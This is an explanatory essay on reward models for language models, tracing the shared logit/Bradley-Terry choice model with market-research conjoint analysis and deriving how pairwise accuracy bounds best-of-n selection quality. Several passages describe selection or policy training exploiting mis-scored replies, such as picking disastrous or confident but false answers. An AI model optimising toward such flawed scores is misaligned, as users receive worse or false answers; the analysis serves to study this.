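# Does a reward model's accuracy on pairwise preferences predict the quality of the outputs it selects?

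## Conjoint analysis, reward models and the choice model they share

A reward model takes a request and an AI system's reply to it and returns a number, meant to be higher when the reply is better. Developers of large language models (AI systems that write text) train reward models on human judgments. People choose between two replies to the same request, and the developers adjust the model until it tends to score the chosen replies above the rejected ones. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the model scores the preferred reply higher. But developers want to use the score to pick the best reply out of many, or to train a language model to write better ones, and it is not obvious how well pairwise accuracy predicts success at either task.

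Market researchers have worked on a closely related problem since the 1970s. In conjoint analysis, they ask people to choose among hypothetical products, estimate from the choices how much buyers value each product feature, and recommend a product to launch. The company that pays for the survey cares about its predictions only as a means to a successful launch. Conjoint analysis and reward modeling usually rely on the same statistical model of choice, the multinomial logit, which is called the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options.

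### From survey answers to a product

Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, describe the method as marketers' favorite for learning how buyers trade one product off against another. The analyst lists the features that might matter (brand, size, price), gives each a few levels, and combines the levels into product descriptions according to an experimental design. The design varies the features independently, because if every cheap car in a survey were also small, the analyst couldn't tell whether respondents wanted the low price or the small car. To keep the survey short, the analyst often uses a carefully chosen fraction of all possible combinations.

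In an example from a teaching note on MIT OpenCourseWare, one consumer rates sixteen GPS devices, which cover every combination of two levels of four features. The eight devices that run for 32 hours have an average rating about 30 points higher than the eight that run for 12. This difference is the partworth of the longer battery life, meaning the utility that one level of one feature contributes to the whole. By the same calculation, a price of 150 dollars instead of 250 adds about 41 points, a 3D display about 15, and accuracy to within 5 feet instead of 50 about 10. Adding the partworths for battery life and price to a baseline of 3 predicts a rating of 74 for a cheap, long-lasting device with the worse display and accuracy, which matches the consumer's actual rating. Since a price difference of 100 dollars is worth about 41 points, this consumer would pay roughly 75 dollars for the extra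 twenty hours of battery life.

Ratings are easy to analyze, but shoppers choose products rather than rate them. In choice-based conjoint analysis, respondents pick one product from each of a series of small menus, and the analyst infers the partworths from their choices. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as perhaps the most common form of conjoint analysis today. According to Haaijer and Wedel in *Conjoint Choice Experiments*, analysts have used the multinomial logit model most often for such data.

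Partworths let an analyst score products that nobody has built. The simplest market simulation, described in a textbook chapter from Sawtooth Software, assumes that each respondent buys the available product with the highest summed partworths, then counts the buyers for each product. More refined simulators use a logit rule to turn the sums into purchase probabilities. *Courtyard by Marriott* describes how Marriott used a conjoint study to choose a new hotel chain's target customers, services and building layout, then test marketed the result and launched it nationally. The chain's success is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because nobody built the hotel that a different method would have recommended.

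### From raters' choices to a selected reply

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. They then fine-tune it to imitate example answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Reward modeling starts with comparisons between replies. In one illustration, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply drafts a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A rater marks the polite draft as better. Developers collect many such judgments from a rater population, meaning the people, or in some projects the AI judges, whose choices supply the data.

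The developers then fit the reward model. In the standard construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they add to a language model a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a reply into a single score. During training, the model scores both replies in a comparison, and its parameters are adjusted to raise the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's. Developers commonly go through the data only once, because further passes tend to make the model memorise the particular comparisons.

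They can use the finished score in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n replies to a request from the unchanged language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, much as the simplest conjoint simulator gives each respondent the product with the highest sum. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model, treating it as a policy, a probability distribution over possible replies to each request. Training raises the probability of replies that score well and lowers the probability of replies that score badly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy.

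### Random utility and the logit

Both procedures need a rule that connects an unobserved liking to an observed choice. A random utility model supplies one by supposing that a person chooses the option whose utility is highest at the moment of choosing, and that the utility of option $i$ has a fixed part and a random part:

$$U_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The analyst wants to know $v_i$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affected the choice, such as a passing mood, a careless reading or, when many people supply the data, differences in their tastes.

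Turning this into probabilities requires an assumption about how the random parts vary. In the logit model, they are assumed to be independent, and each follows a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$.

Now suppose that option $i$'s utility comes out at exactly $t$. The option wins if every rival comes out lower. Rival $j$ does so with probability $\exp(-e^{v_j}e^{-t})$, and the probability density of $U_i$ at $t$ is $e^{v_i}e^{-t}\exp(-e^{v_i}e^{-t})$. Independence allows us to multiply these terms together, and the exponents add:

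$$e^{v_i}e^{-t}\exp(-S e^{-t}), \qquad S=\sum_j e^{v_j}$$

where the sum runs over every option on the menu, $i$ included. What remains is to add up over all the values $t$ might take. Writing $z$ for $e^{-t}$ makes the integral an easy one:

$$P(i)=\int_0^\infty e^{v_i}e^{-Sz}\,dz=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

That is the multinomial logit. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* simplifies the derivation by using the fact that the highest of several independent Gumbel utilities is itself a Gumbel utility. This makes the Gumbel convenient because all the alternatives to option $i$ can be treated as one, which reduces a choice among any number of options to a choice between two.

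With only two options, $a$ and $b$, dividing top and bottom by $e^{v_a}$ gives the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_a-v_b)}}=\sigma(v_a-v_b)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. An option has a 50% chance of being chosen when the two utilities are equal, 73% when its utility is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher and 95% when it is three units higher. The formula depends only on the difference between the utilities, so adding the same constant to both has no observable effect.

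Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, collect the arguments for the Gumbel assumption. One, from Thompson and Singh in 1967, is psychological. If the sensation that an option produces is the strongest of many small stimuli, it tends towards a Gumbel distribution under common conditions, whereas if it is their average, it tends towards a normal one. Normal errors lead to the rival Thurstone–Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice it usually fits almost identically to Bradley–Terry. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong curve between utility and choice can bias the inferred rewards, and he develops methods that train a policy without assuming any particular curve. The choice model separately assumes that the random parts are independent, which is doubtful when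 options resemble each other.

### The likelihood both fields maximise

Given a set of observed choices, the analyst looks for the utilities under which those choices would have been most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum. If choice $n$ picked option $i_n$ from menu $C_n$, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell=\sum_n\Big[v_{i_n}-\log\sum_{j\in C_n}e^{v_j}\Big]$$

and when every menu is a pair, with a winner $w_n$ and a loser $l_n$, it shrinks to

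$$\ell=\sum_n\log\sigma(v_{w_n}-v_{l_n})$$

In conjoint analysis, $v$ is a sum of partworths, while in reward modelling it is the network's score. Conjoint analysts maximise the log-likelihood and reward modellers minimise the negative of its average, which is equivalent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the preference model in RLHF as a binary logit. RLHF is not limited to pairs, and *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses the multinomial form to train language models on a rater's pick from several replies.

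Pairwise accuracy depends only on which reply the model scores higher, while this objective also depends on the size of the gap. A comparison lowers the log-likelihood by 3.05 if the model scores the losing reply three units above the winning one, but by only 0.05 if it scores the winning reply three units higher.

McFadden (1976) pointed out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that analysts can also use, or misuse, the multinomial logit without any theory of choice. It then serves as a curve that converts scores into frequencies. Interpreting a fitted score as how much people value a reply requires the further assumption that they chose according to a random utility model.

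### Three replies, fitted by hand

In this example, raters compare three replies, A, B and C, to one request, judging each pair 60 times. Here are two sets of judgments they might return, beside the numbers the fitted model implies.

| | First set | Second set | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 40 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| B preferred to C | 40 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
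| A preferred to C | 48 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Total wins for A, B, C | 88, 60, 32 | 88, 60, 32 | 88, 60, 32 |

In the first set, the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C and 4 to 1 for A over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in utility, so the log-odds for A over B and B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. They do, since 0.693 plus 0.693 is 1.386. If C's utility is set at zero, B's is 0.693 and A's is 1.386.

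Real raters are rarely this consistent. In the second set, each pair splits 44 to 16, which gives log-odds of 1.01. If A leads B by 1.01 and B leads C by 1.01, A should lead C by 2.02, but the observed lead is only 1.01. No three utilities can reproduce all three splits, so the fit has to compromise. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to an option's utility equals the option's observed wins minus its expected wins under the model. At the maximum the slope is zero, so every option's expected wins must match its observed wins.

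B won 60 of its 120 comparisons, exactly half, which places A and C at equal distances above and below it. Write the strengths (the exponentials of the utilities) as $k$, 1 and $1/k$. A's expected wins are then

$$60\times\frac{k}{k+1}+60\times\frac{k^2}{k^2+1}$$

and this has to equal 88. Trying $k=2$ gives 40 plus 48, which is right. The strengths stand in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, and the utilities are the same 1.39, 0.69 and 0 as before.

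The two different sets of judgments produce the same fitted model because, as Hamilton and colleagues show, the Bradley-Terry fit depends on the data only through each option's total wins once the number of comparisons per pair is fixed. The log-likelihood is also the same for both sets, at −106.4, but pairwise accuracy differs. Ranking A over B over C agrees with 128 of the 180 judgments in the first set (71%) and 132 in the second (73%). Best-of-n selection would choose reply A in either case.

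The fitted numbers also allow a forecast of how people would choose among all three replies at once, which no rater was asked to do. People should pick A four times in seven, B twice and C once. A market simulator with a logit rule forecasts market share in the same way. It assumes that the odds between A and B stay the same when C is added, an assumption called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

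Training a policy on the same scores leads back to the same kind of formula. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ to request $x$, $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty for leaving it. When the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, Zeng and colleagues give the best policy as

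$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

If the starting policy wrote A, B and C equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy writes them in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Halving $\beta$ changes the ratio to 16 to 4 to 1, so A makes up 76% of the output. A weaker penalty brings training closer to always picking the top-scoring reply, even if its score is wrong.

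### Thurstone to McFadden

The idea that inconsistent choices carry information comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered an observer who repeatedly compares the same two specimens of handwriting and sometimes changes their answer. He assumed that the perceived excellence of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and used the proportion of judgments favouring one specimen to measure the distance between the two typical values. In his simplest case, where all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, a specimen that wins 76% of the time lies one unit above its rival. Thurstone also extended the method from one observer to a group, which he thought safe for practical purposes so long as prejudices about particular elements of the specimens did not leave the group "split in some curious way". Training a reward model on the pooled judgments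 of many raters relies on much the same assumption.

Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version a year later, for rating chess players. It went largely unnoticed until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it now bears their names. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley looked back on the field and found its most notable uses in food technology, marketing research and sport. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived the formula for menus of any size from an axiom that doesn't involve random utilities. The axiom is that when a menu is shortened, the chance of choosing each remaining option is its share of choices from the full menu, rescaled so that the remaining shares add up to one.

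The economist Daniel McFadden made the model a tool for forecasting demand. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974, makes the utilities depend on measured attributes of the options, such as cost and travel time, so the model can forecast demand for an option that does not exist yet. In Access Magazine, McFadden describes testing it on BART, a rail system then being built in the San Francisco area. The official forecast gave BART about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team surveyed travellers before the system opened and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

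He adds that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons. The model overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would ride the bus once the trains were running. The forecast that planners needed was still almost exactly right, which suggests that good decisions don't always require accurate estimates of preference. But this is a single forecast, and similar errors might have made it less accurate in another city.

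### Known features and raw text

The likelihood is shared, and so is the history. What differs visibly is how each field fills in $v$. In conjoint analysis

$$v=\sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

where each $x_k$ records whether the product has a certain feature level and $\beta_k$ is that level's partworth. In a reward model $v$ is the output of a neural network that takes in the words of the request and the reply. Nobody lists the features, and no parameter of the network stands for politeness or for accuracy in the way that $\beta_k$ stands for a longer battery life.

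Because a conjoint analyst chooses the features, each partworth can be inspected, and an implausible one, such as a preference for paying more, is easy to spot. But the survey can measure only the value of features the analyst included, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it misses qualities such as a car's cuteness. A reward model can respond to anything in the text, including features nobody foresaw. It needs this flexibility because written replies rarely repeat, so a separate utility for each reply, like those fitted above for A, B and C, would be of no use for the next one. The network must generalise from the replies that raters saw to replies that they did not, and it may do so by relying on features that merely happened to accompany the preferred ones. A conjoint design guards against this by varying features independently, whereas the features of replies drawn from a language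 model are already correlated.

The two forms overlap. Zhang and colleagues replaced the sum of partworths with neural networks on two public datasets of choices. On about 15 million dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.9%. On choices between cars, it rose from 61.8% to 68.8%. For the car choices, however, a measure of how well the scores separate the two kinds of answer across all cut-offs barely changed (0.659 to 0.661), so much of the gain in accuracy may come from a better cut-off rather than a better ordering of the cases. Neither experiment tested whether the more accurate model would have recommended better options.

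### Three links between a choice and a good reply

That omission is the general problem. A reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the replies it selects only if three conditions hold.

Raters' choices must be enough to determine the fitted utility. The hand-worked example made this easy, with 60 judgments on every pair and only three replies. Real data are sparse, and the zero point and scale of utility are partly set by convention. When raters disagree, a single set of scores fitted to all their choices may describe none of them.

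The fitted utility then has to lead to the right selection. Small errors may do no harm if the best reply still scores highest, but they may do a great deal of harm if selection favors replies whose scores are too high. Training a policy on the scores adds to this risk, because the policy produces new replies that no rater has compared.

Finally, the outputs that raters prefer have to be good. A hotel chain can almost take this for granted, because a guest who prefers a room and pays for it gives the company what it wants. But when raters compare answers to a medical question, they may prefer a confident, well-written answer that is false.

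The last link raises questions that are easier to treat separately from the statistics, so until the section on whether the outputs raters prefer are better, "quality" means the fixed part $v$ of the rater population's random utility, which we assume is the true utility. "Selected quality" means the average of that true utility over the replies that a scoring rule selects.

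## How far pairwise accuracy constrains the output selected

"Accuracy" can mean several things, and a reward model can be accurate in some senses but not others. The three replies from the hand-worked example are enough to show the differences. Suppose the fitted utilities of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 are the true ones, and the first set of judgments are the raters' choices. The four models below score the replies differently.

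| Scores for A, B, C | Judgments matched | Forecast share preferring A to B | Typical error in utility | Reply picked | Its true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9, 6.9, 0 | 71% | 99.9% | 5.09 | A | 1.39 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.57 | any, at random | 0.69 on average |
| 1.0, 1.1, 0 | 60% | 48% | 0.32 | B | 0.69 |
| 1.39, 0, 0.69 | 60% | 80% | 0.57 | A | 1.39 |

The second column shows pairwise accuracy, the share of the raters' judgments that a model's scores match, with a tie counted as half a match. The first model puts the replies in the right order but matches only 71% of the judgments. No scores could match more, because the raters are inconsistent.

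The third column concerns calibration. A model's choice probabilities are calibrated if, for example, raters choose the favoured reply in about 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a 70% chance. The first model is badly calibrated, since only 67% of judgments favour A over B. The second is calibrated even though its forecasts contain no information about the replies. It gives each reply a 50% chance in every pair, and if the replies are shown in random order, raters choose the first one half the time. Calibration is a fair test only of scores that are meant to be logit utilities. For this reason, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), which measures the calibration of reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2, leaves out two models whose developers fitted them by quantile regression.

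Recovery of utilities, in the fourth column, is a stricter criterion that measures how close the scores are to the true utilities after removing any constant added to all of them. Close scores imply good ordering, because if every score is within a small distance of the true utility, the model can misorder only replies whose utilities differ by less than twice that distance. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves an averaged version, in which a small squared error limits the misordering. Good ordering does not imply close scores, as the first model shows.

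Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, with enough comparisons, a neural network fitted with the Bradley-Terry likelihood recovers the true utilities up to a constant. But the error in a utility difference is roughly the error in the choice probability $p$ divided by $p(1-p)$. Misjudging the probability by one percentage point therefore puts the utility difference off by 0.04 when raters split evenly, and by about 0.5 when they split 98 to 2.

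The last two columns show whether each model picks the top option and the quality of the option it selects. The third model is closer to the true utilities than any of the others, but its pick is no better than a random one. The fourth model matches the same number of judgments as the third and picks the best reply every time.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate replies each, taking the reference scores released with the data as the truth. The judge picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, against 25% for chance. Its gain over a random pick was 21.0% of the gain a perfect pick would bring, a ratio used to compare selected quality across datasets.

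### The worst case for one set of replies

Suppose that a prompt has $n$ candidate replies, no two of them equally good, and measure accuracy against their true order. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the best reply appears in $n-1$ of them. A model that picks the best reply has scored it above all the others, so it must have those $n-1$ pairs right. It need not have any other pair right, because it could put the remaining replies in exactly the reverse of their true order. Its accuracy would then be

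$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{2}{n}$$

and no model that picks the best reply can have a lower one.

The same count gives the highest accuracy a model can have while picking the worst of $n$ replies. Such a model has scored the worst reply above $n-1$ better ones, so it has those $n-1$ pairs wrong. If it orders every other pair correctly, its accuracy is $1-2/n$. With sixteen replies, a model can always pick the worst while ordering 87.5% of pairs correctly, or always pick the best while ordering only 12.5% correctly.

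A reward model's pairwise accuracy limits how low the reply it selects can rank, but only loosely. If the model selects the $k$-th best reply, it has scored that reply above $k-1$ better ones, so it has misordered at least $k-1$ pairs. Sixteen replies form 120 pairs, so a model with 95% accuracy misorders six of them and could select a reply as low as the seventh best. Only 100% accuracy guarantees that the model selects the best reply. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no other scores can do better than perfectly ordered ones in best-of-n selection.

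These bounds describe a single set, but a fixed scoring rule can also do great harm with few mistakes when best-of-n selection draws a new set every time, even though the worst reply in one set may be middling in the next. Suppose a policy writes a disastrous reply 1% of the time, and a reward model scores disasters above everything else and orders all other pairs correctly. The model is wrong only about pairs that contain exactly one disaster, which make up $2\times0.01\times0.99$, or 1.98%, of random pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. Yet best-of-16 selection returns a disaster whenever at least one of the sixteen draws is a disaster, which happens 15% of the time, compared with 1% for a reply picked at random. With a hundred draws, the rate rises to 63%.

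### When score and quality are jointly normal

Most errors are less adversarial than this, and a standard model of them gives a much more encouraging result. Suppose that, across a policy's replies to a prompt, score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho > 0$, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. For two replies drawn at random, the differences in score and quality are also jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and the reward model orders the pair correctly if the two differences have the same sign.

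The chance of that is a matter of geometry. After a suitable rescaling, the pair of differences becomes a random point whose direction from the origin is equally likely to be any angle. The line on which the score difference is zero and the line on which the quality difference is zero cross at an angle of $\arccos\rho$. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges of that angle, which together fill $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the circle. Accuracy is the rest:

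$$a=1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Selected quality is easier. Under joint normality, a reply with score $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The selected reply's expected score is $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws. Selected quality is therefore

$$\rho\,m_n=m_n\sin\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves an equivalent result for a score that is the sum of true quality and an irrelevant, normally distributed part. In that setting $\rho=1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the irrelevant part divided by the variance of quality. The table gives the selected quality at three accuracies, in standard deviations above the policy's average reply.

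| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Noise ratio $\lambda$ | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 3.9 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 2.23 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

A model with 75% accuracy, whose scores contain as much noise as information, captures 71% of the possible gain, and one with 85% accuracy captures 89%. Improving a poor model raises the quality of the selected output more than improving a good one. With sixteen draws, going from 65% to 75% accuracy adds 0.45 standard deviations, while going from 85% to 100% adds 0.19. More draws can also make up for a less accurate model. A hundred draws scored at 75% accuracy give the same selected quality as sixteen draws scored perfectly.

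All of this assumes that expected quality rises linearly with score, even among the highest scores. The disaster example violates this assumption because expected quality collapses in the top 1% of scores.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows what replaces $\rho$ in general. Rank replies by score, let $u$ run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and write $Q(u)$ for the expected quality of a reply at rank $u$. The highest of $n$ random ranks has probability density $nu^{n-1}$, so selected quality is

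$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

and nothing about the score matters except the curve $Q$. With sixteen draws, 81% of the selected replies come from the top tenth of scores. Only 19% of random pairs contain a reply from the top tenth, and only 1% compare two of them. Pairwise accuracy is thus mostly a measurement of the part of the curve that selection seldom uses. If answers are simply right or wrong, wrong ones can even dominate selection with a lower average score, provided their scores vary enough, as Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show.

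In the normal case, the share of the possible gain equals $\rho$. Landesberg's data allow a rough check. He ran five language models as judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts and reported each judge's correlation between score and reference quality among replies to the same prompt.

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
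| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.23 | 19% |

The formula is never off by more than six points, which is impressive given that the scores are certainly not normally distributed. But selecting from only four candidates rarely reaches far into the tail, where the relationship is most likely to stop being linear.

Estimating correlation from accuracy works less well. In the 5,000-prompt test, the judge was right about 67.6% of the pairs in which neither its scores nor the reference scores were tied. The formula converts this to a correlation of 0.53, about twice the 0.27 that Landesberg measured. The main problem is that the judge used only about twenty different scores and gave both outputs the same score in two thirds of all pairs. Counting ties as half right lowers accuracy to 55.2% and the implied correlation to 0.16, which is too low.

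Pairwise accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. Adding deliberately unhelpful replies to the test raised accuracy on untied pairs to 88.2%, although the judge had become no better at telling decent replies apart.

### Noisy labels and near-ties

So far accuracy has meant agreement with the true order. In practice, evaluators can only compare a model with raters' choices, and raters make mistakes. Suppose that a rater orders a pair correctly with probability $q$ and the model does so with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent. The model agrees with the rater if both are right or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is

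$$m=qa+(1-q)(1-a)$$

A perfect model scores $q$, and a coin flip scores 50% however good the raters are. Label noise pulls every model that beats chance towards 50%. Anyone who knows $q$ can undo the pull by solving for the true accuracy:

$$a=\frac{m-(1-q)}{2q-1}$$

Conjoint researchers have estimated $q$ by asking the same question twice. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published political science studies. A few moments after each respondent's first choice, they showed the same pair again with left and right switched. Respondents made the same choice 77% of the time on average, and none of the 9,472 people surveyed reported noticing a repeated question. Two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 75% implies that about 15% of answers are mistaken. Clayton and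 colleagues correct their survey estimates with an equation of the same form as the one above.

If $q$ is 85%, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 79%; if $q$ is 75%, it corresponds to 90%. In the normal case with sixteen draws, selected quality would then be 1.38 or 1.68 standard deviations, rather than the 1.04 obtained by treating 70% as the true accuracy. So a reward model that seems mediocre on noisy labels may select very well, and the same model can have quite different accuracies on two benchmarks with different labelling quality. However, asking one person twice reveals only their slips, not lasting differences in taste between raters, which also lower measured accuracy.

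The calculation is weakest in assuming that raters and models err independently. Both probably err most often when two replies are nearly equal in quality. Suppose rater and model are always right on the easy half of pairs, and each is right 60% of the time, independently, on the hard half. Each is then right on 80% of pairs overall. The model's measured accuracy is 76%, with 50 points from the easy half and 26 from the hard half. Given that 76% and a $q$ of 80%, the correction puts the model's true accuracy at 93%, which is too high because rater and model find the same pairs hard.

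Conjoint researchers don't yet know how strongly mistakes concentrate on near-ties. Clayton and colleagues found that respondents were about equally reliable whether the two profiles were similar or very different. This does not directly test the Bradley-Terry model's prediction of more mistakes when *utilities* are close, because two political candidates can differ in every respect and still be equally attractive. The evidence is clearer for AI judges. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare replies directly in pairs, its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

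If mistakes fall mainly on near-ties, they lower the quality of the selected replies only slightly, because choosing the worse of two replies loses only the difference in quality between them. In the normal case at 75% accuracy, the average quality gap is 0.66 standard deviations for misordered pairs and 1.28 for correctly ordered ones. The misordered pairs make up a quarter of all pairs but only 15% of the total quality gap.

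For the same reason, the rate at which a model picks the best reply can understate the quality of its selections. A model that always picked the second-best of sixteen normally distributed replies would never pick the best one, but its selected quality would be 1.28, slightly more than the 75%-accurate model achieves.

Whether misranking a near-tie is harmless depends on the other quality gaps in the set. Landesberg gives the example of four replies with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Reversing the last three lowers accuracy to 50%, but the reward model still picks the best reply. Swapping only the first two leaves accuracy at 83%, but the model then picks the 0.70 reply, which is worse than the 0.74 average of a random pick.

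### What best-of-n selection can do without

High pairwise accuracy is not necessary for good selection, and this holds beyond contrived single sets. Suppose a model recognises the best fifth of a policy's replies and orders them correctly, but scores the rest at random below them. It correctly orders the 36% of pairs that include a reply from the top fifth and half of the other 64%, for an accuracy of 68%. Sixteen draws include at least one reply from the top fifth 97% of the time, and the model then always picks the best reply. If quality is normally distributed, its picks average about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for always picking the best of the sixteen. A model with the same accuracy whose scores were jointly normal with quality would average 0.95. If the first model instead ranked the lower four fifths in reverse order, its accuracy would fall to 36%,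 well below chance, but the average quality of its picks would barely fall.

Because selection depends only on how scores order the replies, mainly near the top, the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model are also unnecessary. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call scores order-consistent if they rank every pair of replies, including replies to different prompts, as the true utilities do. Such scores are an increasing function of the true utilities, so they select the same replies. Best-of-n requires less than order consistency, because it compares only replies to the same prompt.

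They also prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy annotations must be close to order-consistent. But the guarantee is weak at realistic noise levels. Even for a model that agreed with 99% of annotations, the highest true accuracy the proof could guarantee is 60%. No model could reach 99% agreement with annotators who choose differently a quarter of the time when they see the same question twice.

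Their experiments are more informative. As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, they trained ordinary classifiers to predict from a single reply whether it won or lost its comparison, and used the classifier's output as the reply's score. In over 12,000 runs, they varied the language model, the dataset, the number of comparisons and the share of wrong labels (5% to 38%). They judged each reward model by the quality of the replies it selected from 500 candidates.

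The classifiers generally selected better replies than the Bradley-Terry models, which did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues used a separate "golden" reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results, and their programmed noise made close pairs the most likely to be mislabelled. The ranking of the two methods may therefore not carry over to human raters. The experiments still show that a reward model can select well without the Bradley-Terry form.

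In a more direct test, Landesberg recalibrated the scores of his five judges with fitted increasing curves. This brought them closer to the reference scores and raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain that the judges captured changed by only 0.3 percentage points. A strictly increasing curve cannot change which output is selected, but the fitted curves may have flat stretches, which create a few new ties.

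Training a policy requires more than the correct order of outputs. In the hand-worked example, training with $\beta$ at 1 gave a policy that writes A, B and C in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Scores of 1.39, 0.10 and 0 have the same order but would have given a ratio of about 4 to 1.1 to 1, and adjusting $\beta$ cannot turn one policy into the other. Kallus shows that if the penalty's strength is adjusted so that the policy ends up at a fixed average distance from its starting point, training requires knowing the utilities except for an additive constant, which can differ between prompts, and a positive scale factor, which is the same for all prompts.

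Even so, his methods can leave the link function, the curve between utility and choice, unspecified. They assume that the set of policies under consideration contains the best one. Under that assumption, the chance of preferring one reply to another follows a single-index model, which means it depends, through some increasing curve, only on the difference between two quantities computed from the policy itself. The spacing of the utilities is still recoverable if the comparisons are rich enough, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and a curve that bends the scale would generally violate this equality.

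*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that reinforcement learning with a perfectly accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than with a less accurate one. In best-of-n selection, though, no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one.

### Error rates and the number of draws

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, connect pairwise mistakes to best-of-n selection without assuming normality. Their error $\varepsilon$ is the share of random pairs from the starting policy that the model orders differently from the truth, with a tie on one side counting as half, so it is one minus accuracy in the absence of label noise. They judge a selection method by its win rate, the chance that the selected reply is truly better than a fresh reply from the starting policy. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$,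 they prove that best-of-n selection falls short of that policy's win rate by at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_0),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The first term accounts for the reward model's mistakes and grows with the number of draws. Best-of-n selection can make a reply at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting policy $\pi_0$. So if mistakes affect a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary pairs, they can affect at most a share $n\varepsilon$ of pairs in which one reply was selected this way. In the disaster example, $\varepsilon$ is 1.98% and $n\varepsilon$ is 32% for sixteen draws, which is above the 15% of selections that end in disaster.

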